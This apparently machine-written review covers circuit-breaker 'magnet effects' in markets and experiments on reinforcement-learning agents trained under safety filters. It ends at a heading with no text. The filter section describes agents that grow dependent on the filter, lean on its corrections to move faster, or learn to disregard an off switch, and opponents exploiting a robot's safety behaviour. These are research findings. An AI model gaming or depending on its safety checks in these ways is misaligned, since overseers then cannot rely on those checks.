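If the threshold is 1 percent away and the remaining volatility is 1 percent, the price finishes below the threshold about 16 percent of the time, and the chance of a hit is twice that, about 32 percent. If volatility rises to 1.5 percent, the chance of finishing below rises to about 25 percent and the chance of a hit to about 50 percent.

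| Distance to threshold | Chance of a hit, volatility 1% | Chance of a hit, volatility 1.5% | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3 |
| 2% | 4.6% | 18.2% | 13.7 |
| 1% | 31.7% | 50.5% | 18.8 |
| 0.5% | 61.7% | 73.9% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 2.7 |

Extra volatility increases the chance of reaching the threshold most when the price is a moderate distance away. If the price is far away, it is unlikely to reach the threshold even with the extra volatility, and if it is very close, it will almost certainly reach it anyway.

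Early selling can also reinforce itself in this example. At a distance of 2 percent, the fund waits if it expects a calm volatility of 1 percent, because the 4.6 percent chance of a halt is below its cutoff of 11 percent. If it expects a volatility of 1.5 percent, the chance is 18.2 percent and it sells. If volatility rises from 1 to 1.5 percent only because many such funds sell, whichever expectation they share proves correct.

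### Optimists, pessimists and a market closure

This example does not explain why the fund has to sell. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive the selling from investors' own choices, in a market where no one panics or is required to trade. An earlier draft with the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), explains the mechanism in detail.

Two types of investor trade one stock and can lend to each other. Each type values its final wealth *W* at ln *W*, which falls without limit as *W* approaches zero, so neither accepts any chance of losing everything, however small. They disagree about how fast the stock's payout will grow. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes its mind. Nobody has private information, trading is free, and no investor is large enough to move the price. Once the price falls 5 percent from its opening level,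 the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

In the main example, optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and their forecast is correct. Pessimists expect the payout to grow by 2 percentage points less over a day than optimists do. The payout's volatility is 3 percent a day, or about 47 percent a year, a level the US market reaches only in a crisis.

While the market is open, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more stock than they could otherwise afford. They can sell a little each time the price falls, so they never lose everything. They cannot sell after a closure, and the payout could in principle fall by any amount. Any remaining debt could therefore ruin them, so they pay off all of it when the market closes. Pessimists have been betting against the stock by selling borrowed shares, and they end those bets for the same reason. With no one lending or borrowing, everyone's wealth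 is entirely in the stock. The price has to fall until pessimists are willing to hold nothing else, so their opinion sets the closing price even if they own very little.

Suppose a quarter of the day has passed and the stock is worth 100 to optimists and 98.5 to pessimists. Without a breaker, the price is an average of the two values weighted by wealth, or about 99.85 if optimists still own 90 percent of the wealth. At a closure, the price has to be 98.5. Optimists expect this and start reducing their debts before the threshold, so the price moves from near their value toward the pessimists' value as the threshold approaches. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price by more than it would without a breaker. In the draft, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent at this time of day, almost twice the level without a breaker. The effect is smaller later in the day because a shorter closure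 leaves investors less to disagree about. When three quarters of the day has passed, volatility reaches 4.5 percent instead of 3.

Surprisingly, volatility near the threshold rises most when pessimists own the smallest share of wealth. If they owned half the wealth in this example, the price without a breaker would already be about 99.24 and could fall only another 0.74, instead of 1.35.

Chen and colleagues measure the magnet effect by comparing the chance that the price reaches the threshold within 10, 30 or 90 minutes in markets with and without a breaker. As in the table, the difference is negligible far from the threshold, grows as the price approaches it, then shrinks to zero at the threshold. A halt triggered by rising prices has the opposite effect in this model. Pessimists set the price at that closure too, which holds the price down as it approaches the upper threshold and makes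 it less likely to get there.

In the draft, the breaker reduces the number of days on which the highest and lowest prices differ by more than 6.5 percent, but increases the number on which they differ by between 4.5 and 6.5 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude in the draft that the breaker makes investors worse off because it stops them from sharing risk. In the published article, however, they find that a breaker can harm or help investors, depending on whether the investors trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs. They also report that stock-index futures data support their predictions about prices and trading near the threshold.

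The size and even the direction of the magnet effect depend on the assumption that any debt could lead to ruin. The draft tests this with a version of the model in which the price moves in 500 discrete steps, so the payout cannot fall below about half its starting value. Optimists can then keep some debt during a closure. The breaker still lowers prices and raises volatility by about as much as before if optimists start with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but it raises prices and reduces volatility if they start with 90 percent, as in the main example. The prediction is therefore most reliable when the investors who would have to give up their debts are not rich enough to hold the whole market without much borrowing.

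### Why old data understate how often a trigger will fire

Chen and colleagues warn that regulators choosing a threshold will underestimate how often it will be crossed if they rely on past prices, because past investors had no halt to prepare for.

Suppose daily volatility has been 1 percent. By the reflection principle, the price would hit a threshold 3 percent below the open on 0.27 percent of days, or about once in 370 trading days. Now suppose the rule makes traders nervous only when the price is within one percentage point of the threshold, and volatility there rises to 1.5 percent a day. The chance of a hit becomes 0.61 percent, or about once in 160 trading days. The circuit breaker would trigger more than twice as often as predicted from the old data, although trading would be unchanged on most days.

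In the draft, the error is larger for tight thresholds. China's breaker had a 5 percent threshold and fired on two of its first four days in January 2016, as Vereckey recounts. A model cannot establish that anticipation caused those halts, since the Chinese market was already volatile. But the same error could affect any trigger that designers calibrate on the behavior of agents who did not yet know about it.

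### The case for a pause

Supporters of halts mostly point to what happens after trading stops. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, argue that the way orders work can cause a market to crash. Suppose a buyer thinks a stock is worth $95 and sees a price of $90. In a fast market, she might pay $97. She can set a maximum price, but then her order cannot adjust to what she would have learned from other people's orders. When selling is very heavy, such buyers hold back, and the price can move far from the level that full information would support. A well-designed halt could help the market absorb the selling, because orders from both sides accumulate during the pause and the exchange can find one price that matches them.

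Subrahmanyam's review adds that a halt gives investors who borrowed to buy shares time to find cash. When prices fall, brokers demand more cash from these investors and may sell the shares of those who cannot pay within minutes, which lowers prices further. In the model of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, borrowers sell because they expect a halt. Which effect is larger depends on whether borrowers near the threshold are temporarily short of cash or have more debt than they could safely carry through a closure.

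*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) contrasts two views of trading halts. Albert Kyle argued in 1988 that a halt calms the market because participants can take in the news, revise their positions and collect money they are owed. Eugene Fama argued that a halt only postpones volatility until trading resumes. In 1998, Lawrence Harris thought that a halt may help if uninformed orders are moving the price, but that it slows the spread of information if the orders reflect real news.

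These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out the market flaws that Greenwald and Stein assume, so a halt in their model cannot restore missing information. They present the model as a benchmark for the costs of halts and accept that measuring the benefits would require a model with such flaws. A halt could both become more likely because traders expect it and improve their information once it occurs. An overview by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concludes that most theoretical results weigh against halting trade, though it mentions cases in which limiting prices may benefit society.

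### Runs, and triggers that measure something else

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model a market in which some investors sell early even without a circuit breaker. Investors can trade in two periods, and in either period a shock may give all of them a reason to sell for cash. A dealer buys whatever they sell but pays less for each additional share, and investors who sell in the same period do not know whose order will go first. Some therefore sell in the first period without needing to, to get ahead of the others in case a shock comes later, which is wasteful if no shock comes.

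An ideal breaker would close the market in the first period only if there had been no shock. A regulator may be unable to tell whether investors are selling because they need cash or because they are afraid, so the best threshold depends on how likely each reason is. The breaker should be loose if a shock is likely to be under way already, so that investors can get cash, and tight if a later shock is moderately likely, because many investors will then sell out of fear.

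If a later shock is possible but unlikely, a tight breaker can cause the run it is meant to prevent, because it limits what investors can lose by joining in. Suppose the dealer pays 8, 6, 4 and 2 for four shares. Without a breaker, four investors who rush to sell receive 5 on average. If the exchange closes after two sales, the two who get through receive 7 on average and the others keep their shares. An investor who values her share at 6.5 would therefore join the rush only if there were a breaker. Bongaerts and colleagues consider this consistent with the failure of the Chinese breaker, which Chen's model explains differently. They conclude that exchanges should have no breaker under some conditions.

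A halt could also depend on a measure other than price, such as volatility. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) model a market in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price. In their model, a halt at a set price pulls the price toward that level and raises volatility on the way. A halt at a set level of volatility reduces these side effects, probably in part because traders no longer face a particular price at which they lose the chance to sell. But early selling also raises volatility, so traders who fear a volatility halt could still help to trigger it. Lera and colleagues describe their proposal as a first step and claim only that it mitigates the problem.

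### Laboratory markets with information that may not exist

In a laboratory, an experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt and control what each trader knows. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) summarizes their 2001 experiment, in which some traders had private information in every period. Circuit breakers did not stop prices from moving toward the value that the informed traders knew, but traders traded earlier when they expected a halt, as Subrahmanyam had predicted.

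In their next experiment, uninformed traders could not be sure whether anyone else was informed. They ran nine markets, each with eight traders and 15 periods. The traders, mostly master's students at Georgia Tech, bought and sold certificates that paid a dividend at the end of the period. The dividend ranged from $3.50 to $6.50 and averaged $5. In each period there was a 50 percent chance that two of the eight traders knew the dividend in advance. Half the traders paid a 30 percent tax on dividends and half paid none, which gave them a reason to trade even without information.

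In three markets, trading ran for four minutes without interruption. In three others, a circuit breaker could close the market for the rest of the period, and in the last three it could halt trading for 30 seconds. A trade priced 10 to 20 percent away from $5 had a 50 percent chance of triggering the breaker, and a trade more than 20 percent away had a 90 percent chance.

When nobody had private information, the price should have stayed near $5. The table shows how often it did not. A false alarm is a period in which three or more trades in a row were at least 10 percent away from $5 and the closing price was at least 15 percent away.

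| Rule | Trades at least 10% away from $5, later periods | False alarms in 24 periods |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 4.9% | 0 |
| Closure for the rest of the period | 10.7% | 1 |
| Halt of 30 seconds | 52.3% | 7 |

Temporary halts occurred in nine of the 24 periods. In seven of those, once trading resumed, the price stayed near the level that had triggered the halt or moved further from $5. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave traders time to dwell on unimportant signals and convince themselves that someone had information they lacked. The halt rule may also have contributed. After a halt, the breaker measured further movements from the last price instead of from $5, which could have made the wrong price look normal.

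This problem comes from what traders do after a halt, not from a magnet effect. Trading volume per second did not differ significantly between the three rules, so the experiment did not reproduce the advance trading seen in an experiment a year earlier. Ackert and colleagues point out that traders in the earlier experiment knew that some of them were informed, which gave them more reason to hurry.

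The evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest, because each rule was tested on only three groups of traders and many of the trades came from the same few people. When Ackert and colleagues compared average price errors across whole markets, the difference between the rules fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

### Selling under good and poor information

Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested whether a pause helps people who are about to join a run. The subjects were 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, playing in groups of four. Each held one share and chose only whether and when to sell it. Rounds lasted 32 seconds on average, and the state was equally likely to be good or bad. A share was worth 20 at the end of the round in the good state, while in the bad state everyone still holding a share had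 to sell it to the market. The first seller received 8, the next 6, then 4 and 2.

The group does best if everyone holds. In the bad state the four shares bring in 20 in total whether people sell early or late, and in the good state each early sale gives up a share worth 20 for at most 8. But each person wants to sell first if the bad state is coming. Let π be the probability of the bad state. If the other three hold until the end, holding is worth 20(1 − π) + 5π on average, because a forced seller receives an average of 5. Selling first brings 8, which is better once π exceeds 0.8. Someone who expects to be last would receive only 2 in the bad state, so she would rather sell first once π exceeds about 0.67. Magnani and Munro therefore predicted that the first sale would come when π was between 0.67 and 0.8.

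Every four seconds the group saw a new signal about the state. Signals were correct 67.5 percent of the time in sessions with good information and 53 percent of the time in sessions with poor information. Half of the treatments also had a breaker. If two people tried to sell within three seconds of each other, the market froze for 10 seconds, at most once per round. Two signals arrived during a freeze, and the probability that both were correct was 0.675², or about 46 percent, with good information and about 28 percent with poor information.

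People sold earlier than the theory predicted. In sessions without a breaker, the first sale came at an average π of about 0.58 with good information and 0.52 with poor information, when they had learned almost nothing from the signals. Magnani and Munro suggest risk aversion may explain this, since their theory assumes people care only about average payoffs.

With poor information, the first sale came about 3 seconds earlier when there was a breaker, as the magnet effect predicts. With good information, the difference was small and not significant. The evidence for the magnet effect is fragile, because the interaction between the breaker and poor information was barely significant (p = 0.049). The breaker had no detectable effect on the value of π at which people first sold, but this is compatible with the earlier sales because π barely changes in 3 seconds when the signals are so weak.

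The breaker's effect on earnings also depended on the quality of the information. Magnani and Munro measured what each group earned in the good state as a share of what it would have earned by holding. With good information, the breaker raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and by more in the second half of the session. With poor information, it lowered the share by 5.6 points, but in the second half the loss was only 2.4 points and no longer significant. The harm may therefore have come partly from inexperience.

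Neither laboratory experiment tested the mechanism in Chen's model, because the traders had no debts to pay off before a closure. The triggers were also unlike real ones. Magnani and Munro's breaker tripped after two attempted sales, so one trader could account for half of the trigger, which is far more influence than most real traders have.

### A simulated market in which nobody expects the halt

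Computer simulations can include more traders than laboratory experiments, but the programmer has to decide how those traders behave. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates 1,000 traders in one stock with a true value of 10,000. Each trader combines an estimate of that value with recent price trends and random noise, in proportions that stay fixed throughout the run. For part of the run, 15 percent of orders become mistaken sales at whatever price buyers are offering. As the price drops, traders also start selling to limit their losses.

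Mizuta and Yagi tested 35 combinations of price band and time window for both a price limit and a circuit breaker, and ran each one 100 times. With a band too wide to have an effect, the price fell by about 2,054 on average. When the rule allowed a move of at most 100 within 10,000 time steps, the price fell by only 315 under both the price limit and the circuit breaker. With the same band and a window of 1,000 steps, it fell by 2,000 under the price limit and 1,222 under the circuit breaker.

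Much of this benefit comes from how the simulation is set up. The mistaken orders last for a fixed time, and that time keeps running during a halt, so every halt removes some of them. Mizuta and Yagi accordingly prefer the breaker only for single stocks that fall because of mistaken orders. The simulated traders also ignore the rule and don't learn from earlier halts, so the magnet effect cannot occur. The simulation therefore estimates the mechanical effect of a halt, before anyone adapts to it.

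Investors who adapt to a price limit, even in a simple way, can make the price fall further. Under the ordinary limit, sell orders priced below the band move to its lower edge. Mizuta and Yagi also tried a version that cancels those orders, but they consider it unrealistic because real investors who know the limit would place their orders exactly at the edge. With a band of 20 and a window of 2,000 steps, the price fell by about 210 when the exchange canceled the orders, almost the same as the 207 under the breaker. It fell by 302 when the orders collected at the edge, because the shares for sale there kept the price from recovering.

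## Experiments with agents trained under a safety filter

The most direct way to test whether a trained agent depends on its safety filter is to switch the filter off and run the agent again. The results vary greatly with how much each intervention reduced the agent's reward during training.

### How a filter decides

Filters differ in how they determine the set of states from which the system can still keep itself safe. An *explicit* filter uses a formula the designers work out in advance, such as the cart's stopping distance. An *implicit* filter instead simulates the proposed action followed by the backup controller, and allows the action only if the simulated run stays safe. Hamilton and colleagues built one to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, simulating up to 100 steps of the backup controller for each proposed action. Simulation takes more computation while the system runs,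 but a formula for a complicated machine is hard to find unless the designers accept a set of states that is far too small.

Filters also differ in what they do after rejecting an action. A *simplex* filter hands control to the backup. An *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) instead executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*_agent‖ over all actions *u* that keep the system in the safe set.

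A simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, whereas an ASIF makes many small corrections. If an agent tries to accelerate a cart at 2 meters per second squared when anything up to 0.5 is safe, the ASIF reduces the acceleration to 0.5, while the simplex filter brakes. In spacecraft docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues, agents that had learned to respect a speed limit set off an explicit simplex filter about once per flight and an explicit ASIF about 135 times. Comparing how often two agents set off their filters is therefore of little use unless the filters are of the same type.

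### Docking with the filter on and off

In the docking task, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from a larger one and must come within 20 meters of it at no more than 0.2 meters per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 meters per second at a distance of 100 meters to 0.24 at 20 meters. The agent earns reward for getting closer and 1 point for docking. It loses 1 point for crashing, straying too far or running out of time. In some training runs, it also loses 0.001 points for every step on which the filter intervenes.

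For each setup, Hamilton and colleagues tested each of the ten agents 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives their results for an implicit simplex filter and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. The spacecraft moves in a plane in the 2D task and in all directions in the 3D task.

| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Interventions per flight, filter on |
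|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 191 |
| 2D | No filter, penalty for speeding | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| 2D | Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 137 |
| 2D | Filter, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 108 |
| 3D | No filter, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 178 |
| 3D | No filter, penalty for speeding | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 3D | Filter, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 | 153 |
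| 3D | Filter, penalty for interventions | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

In the 2D task, agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked 92 percent of the time with the filter and 34 percent without it. For agents trained with the penalty, success still fell from 73 percent with the filter to 46 percent without it. In the 3D task, agents trained with the penalty did no worse without the filter.

Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it. But the first row of the table shows that agents trained without the filter also did much worse when it was off, docking 27 percent of the time instead of 73. That was slightly worse than the agents trained with the filter did when it was off. So the filter probably did not stop agents from learning a skill they would otherwise have had. Neither group had much reason to learn the speed limit, because the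 first was not penalized for speeding and the filter kept the second from speeding. Agents that trained without any filter but lost points for speeding docked 93 percent of the time on their own.

The penalty may have only partly worked in the 2D task because it was too small. Each intervention deducts 0.001 points, so 108 interventions deduct about 0.11, while docking earns 1. An agent could therefore rely on the filter for a whole flight and still gain far more from docking than it lost in penalties. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

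With ten agents per row, one agent can move the average by as much as 10 percentage points, so chance may also account for some of the difference between the 2D and 3D results. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that an agent's random seed determines whether it becomes dependent, citing the large standard deviations around the success rates. Those figures cannot support the conclusion, because when every flight counts as 0 or 1, the standard deviation depends only on the average. For a success rate of 0.34 it is √(0.34 × 0.66), or 0.47, which is exactly the published value. It would be about the same whether three or four of the ten agents always docked and the rest never did, or all ten docked a third of the time.

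### Many interventions without dependence or seeking

An agent can trigger its safety filter on most steps and still finish the task without it. Hamilton and colleagues trained agents on a 2D docking task with an explicit simplex filter and no penalty. The filter intervened on 242 of the 349 steps in an average flight, but removing it lowered the success rate only from 85 to 83 percent. Without the filter, however, the agents broke a safety limit on about 155 of 230 steps. A test that counted only successful dockings would have missed that the agents depended on the filter to fly safely.

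Agents trained with the implicit simplex filter and no penalty depended on the filter but did not seek its interventions. Interventions took up 28 percent of their steps, compared with about 30 percent for agents that had never trained with a filter but were run under this one.

Agents trained with the explicit ASIF come closer to seeking its interventions. The filter corrected 88 percent of their steps, compared with 65 percent for agents that had never trained with it. The agents trained with the filter docked 96 percent of the time when it was on and 23 percent when it was off. With the filter on, their flights took 327 steps, compared with 496 for the other group, probably because an agent can push forward as hard as possible and let the ASIF trim each action to the fastest speed allowed. The trigger fired more often per step but less often per flight, as corrections per flight fell from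 320 to 288. Here the small penalty made a clear difference, cutting the share of corrected steps to 39 percent and raising the docking rate without the filter to 80 percent.

### The learning algorithm and the recorded action

Hamilton and colleagues saw dependence on the filter more often with PPO than with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. The docking task is a poor test for comparing the two algorithms, because SAC agents almost never docked even with the filter on. The task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind. On the simpler pendulum task, agents using either algorithm balanced just as well without the filter in most setups. The reward is highest when the pendulum stands upright, far from the limit, so pursuing reward also keeps the agent safe.

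Agents became severely dependent on the filter, even in the pendulum task, when the training data recorded the action the filter executed as if PPO had chosen it. These agents kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only 65 steps on average without it. In the docking task, agents trained this way with an explicit simplex filter never succeeded, and the filter intervened on almost every step.

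PPO's update assumes that the recorded actions came from its own policy. If the filter's actions are recorded instead, the agent gets no feedback on the actions it proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore recommends recording the proposed action for on-policy algorithms, while off-policy algorithms can use either. Recording the executed action lets Q-learning disregard an off switch, but it can leave a PPO agent unable to act without its filter.

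### How large the penalty has to be

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty that Hamilton's group had kept fixed. Their simulated drone has to fly a figure eight in 5 seconds. The position limits are 5 percent tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The filter plans 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. Each correction reduces the PPO agent's reward by α‖*u*_proposed − *u*_executed‖², where α is the penalty weight, so doubling the size of a correction quadruples the penalty.

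The highest possible return is 250, and it measures only how closely the drone follows the path.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

A designer who looked only at the scores with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, and the resulting drone could hardly fly without its filter. A weight of 10 lowered the score with the filter on by about 3 points, but kept the average return from falling when the filter was removed. The returns without the filter varied much more, though, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14, so some flights must have gone badly. Drones from every setup also broke their limits once the filter was off, though less often at higher weights. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues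 conclude that operators should leave the filter on even if the drone was trained with a penalty for corrections.

The first row shows the opposite problem. Agents trained without a filter lost 22 points when they flew with one, because they kept proposing actions that the filter rejected. The drone then jerks back and forth as the policy repeatedly steers toward the limit and the filter corrects it, which engineers call chattering. In tests on a real drone, agents trained with the filter at a weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for agents with neither filter nor penalty. However, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits scored 312. Most of the gain may therefore have come from learning about the limits, which agents could do with either the filter or the penalty.

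### When the best policy never trips the filter

A penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid the trigger, but the agent can do so only under certain conditions, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) works out. The paper's filter intervenes when it estimates that letting the agent's action go through before the backup takes over would raise the risk of ending in an unsafe state by more than a threshold η, compared with the backup taking over at once. The backup then steers the robot to safety, but the agent's training record stops at the intervention with a reward of −1, while all other rewards lie between 0 and 1.

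Suppose the filter accepts at least one action in every state. Then every optimal policy has zero probability of tripping it. If a policy sometimes proposes rejected actions, replacing each of them with an accepted one avoids the −1, and the rewards that follow are never negative. The new policy therefore earns more, so the original was not optimal.

The result can fail if some states have no acceptable action. For example, a corridor might give 1 point per step for ten steps and end in a state where the filter rejects every action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor is worth 6.5 points, minus 0.35 for the delayed penalty. If the only alternative gives 0.1 points per step forever, which is worth 1 point, the optimal policy is to walk down the corridor and trigger the filter. A larger penalty would deter the agent here, but no finite penalty is large enough for every such task.

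Wagener and colleagues probably ran into this problem. They trained simulated robots to run as fast as possible while keeping one part of the body within a range of heights. A simple filter that checked only the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the robots trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the filter rejected every action in some states. Robots trained with a filter that looked several steps ahead stayed safe without it.

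The theorem covers optimal policies, and trained policies are at best close to optimal. If a policy's return in training is ε below the optimum, its risk without the filter can exceed its risk with the filter by up to ε divided by the size of the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100, so a policy within 0.5 of the optimum would normally count as excellent. With a penalty of 1, the guarantee still allows that policy's risk to rise by 50 percentage points when the filter is removed. A penalty of 10 reduces this to 5 points. This may also explain the drone results, where only the larger weights removed most of the dependence.

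### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can still learn the best behavior under a perfect filter, although designers often worry that a filter will prevent this. A perfect filter never lets the system leave the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever, and it never changes an action that would keep the system there.

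The proof shows that the best return under the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can still learn any safe behavior. It replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the filtered agent always behaves like some safe policy. This result holds only if the agent keeps the same filter after training.

The theorem does not determine how often the agent will trigger the filter. Where braking is the best safe action, a cart earns the same return whether it brakes by itself or leaves the braking to its filter, so training does not favor carts that brake by themselves. Agents can therefore end up dependent on the filter even with a perfect filter and optimal training.

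A penalty breaks this tie, and with a perfect filter it does not reduce the best safe policy's return. Every state in the safe set has at least one safe action, which the filter accepts, so the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and incur no penalties. The condition that Wagener and colleagues need is therefore met automatically.

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters simulates the backup policy until the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. With this filter, SAC agents committed no safety violations during training across five random seeds, and their returns matched or exceeded those of agents without a filter. The filtered agents also learned faster on the circling task, presumably because they lost no time to crashes.

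### Trip rates under a heavy penalty

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) measures how often trained agents trigger a safety filter when each intervention carries a large penalty. The agents balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart, or keep a drone hovering. Each action sets a force and how long to hold it before the agent checks the system again, and the reward favors long holds. If the filter predicts that the system will tilt too far, it replaces the agent's action with a standard controller's and uses the shortest hold. In the simpler tasks, an agent can earn at most 18 points on an ordinary step and loses 100 whenever the filter intervenes.

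The agents that learned well almost never tripped the filter. SAC agents had a trip rate of 0 percent in all of these tasks, whatever the weight on long holds. In the cart and pole task, the best deep Q-learning agents tripped it on 0.04 percent of steps. This fits the prediction that an agent will avoid a trigger that lowers its reward if it has a safe alternative.

The learned policy avoided the trigger without staying far from it, and it used more of the range the filter allowed than a conventional controller that also chose its own holding times. Over 50 seconds, the pendulum's typical tilt was about 5 degrees under the learned policy and 0.2 degrees under the conventional controller. The learned policy also held each action about twice as long.

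The low rates also depended on the test conditions. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart and pole 30 percent lighter than in training, the trip rate rose to 13.9 percent. The filter kept every run safe, but the policy had been trained on a system that responded differently. Training on a range of masses removed this problem. A change in the environment can therefore raise the trip rate of an unchanged policy.

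A strong reward for long holds could also outweigh the penalty during training. Some Q-learning agents then kept extending their holds until the filter was intervening continually, and Haroon and colleagues had to return to an earlier version of the policy. PPO did worst on the pendulum, where it either settled for the shortest holds or "thrashe[d] against" the filter at every setting. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy methods learn more from rare, large penalties because they store and reuse past experience. In the docking experiments, however, PPO learned far better than SAC. The ranking of the algorithms seems to depend on the task and its rewards, so neither study shows that one algorithm is generally safer under a filter.

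### When the filter makes mistakes

No one can compute a perfect filter for most robots. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and their simulated car has more than 40. Their second filter therefore uses a neural network to estimate which states are safe. Some violations still occurred in training, but fewer than without a filter.

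When the filter misses dangers, the agent's behavior under it is no longer always safe, so the first half of the guarantee fails. Unlike a perfect filter, it also creates an incentive for unsafe behavior, because training will favor an unsafe action if it earns more reward and the filter accepts it. The agent then avoids the trigger while remaining dangerous. The violations in Oh's experiment do not show that this happened, since an agent that explores at random would also encounter some of the filter's errors.

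False alarms undermine the second half, because the filter changes actions that were already safe. The most extreme case comes from the 3D docking tests by Hamilton and colleagues. Agents trained with a speeding penalty and no filter docked 80 percent of the time when tested without a filter. With an implicit ASIF added, they docked 3 percent of the time, and the filter intervened on every step. Three other groups of agents, trained under this filter in different ways, all had the same average return and flight length to several decimal places. The filter evidently controlled the spacecraft, and the policies had almost no influence on the outcome. An agent that trains under such a filter cannot learn to avoid the trigger, because its actions make no difference.

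### Opponents that exploit a robot's safety behavior

When robots compete, an opponent can also influence whether the filter intervenes. For example, if a robot always backs away from a possible collision, an opponent may be able to force it out of the way by walking toward it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of contest with four-legged robots.

Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 meter field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster counts as the cause of a collision. A robot can therefore win by reaching the line or by provoking its opponent into a mistake.

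Wu and colleagues trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with this filter in place and kept it on after training. For comparison, they trained policies with four common methods that combine safety and winning in a single policy, such as subtracting points for a violation or ending the game when one occurs. They also tested each of these policies with the filter added only after training.

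A policy's *exploitability* is the difference between what it would earn if both sides played perfectly and what it earns against the opponent best able to beat it. In this symmetric game, perfect play gives each side an expected score of zero. Finding the best possible opponent is impractical, so Wu and colleagues used the strongest one in a pool of policies from all nine methods and measured that opponent's net win rate (wins minus losses, divided by the number of games).

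The strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against the policies trained with the filter and between 0.54 and 0.75 against those trained without it. If every game had a winner, a rate of 0.11 would mean winning about 56 percent of games, and 0.54 would mean winning 77 percent. Adding the filter after training raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points, but it changed win rates by at most about 7 points, and exploitability remained high.

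In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Here, adding the filter only after training could hurt performance badly. Policies trained in games that ended at the first violation won 68 percent of their games without the filter and 46 percent with it, while their rate of safe games hardly changed. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing actions it rejects, so it interrupts them often. The same mismatch made the drones jerk, but in this game an opponent can exploit it.

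Wu and colleagues report who won but not how many interventions each opponent caused, so the experiment does not show that opponents won by deliberately setting off the filter. The figure of 0.11 is a lower bound, because the opponents in the pool had not trained specifically to beat these robots. An opponent that trained against one fixed policy and its filter might find weaknesses that the pool did not.

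Wu and colleagues also proved a version of Oh's theorem for two players. If both robots have perfect filters and their policies are in equilibrium, neither robot can gain by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover an opponent that might break the rules, and the learned filter was far from perfect, since the robot using it still committed a violation in one game in ten. However, the pool included reckless opponents without filters, and they did not do much better than the rest.

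Finally, a person played the attack-and-defense game against the real robots, with ten trials for each method in each role. The robots trained with the filter scored in 7 of 10 attacks, compared with 5 for the best alternative, and defended successfully in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. One of the other methods had no safety violations in defense, but only because the robot crossed the field passively and never challenged the attacker, so it stopped no attacks.

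## Exchange records of traders approaching a halt or price limit

Prices usually speed up before they reach a trading threshold, and they would do so even if no trader knew about the threshold. Exchange records therefore contain many fast approaches to halts and price limits, but only some of them are evidence of a magnet effect.

### Why prices speed up before any threshold

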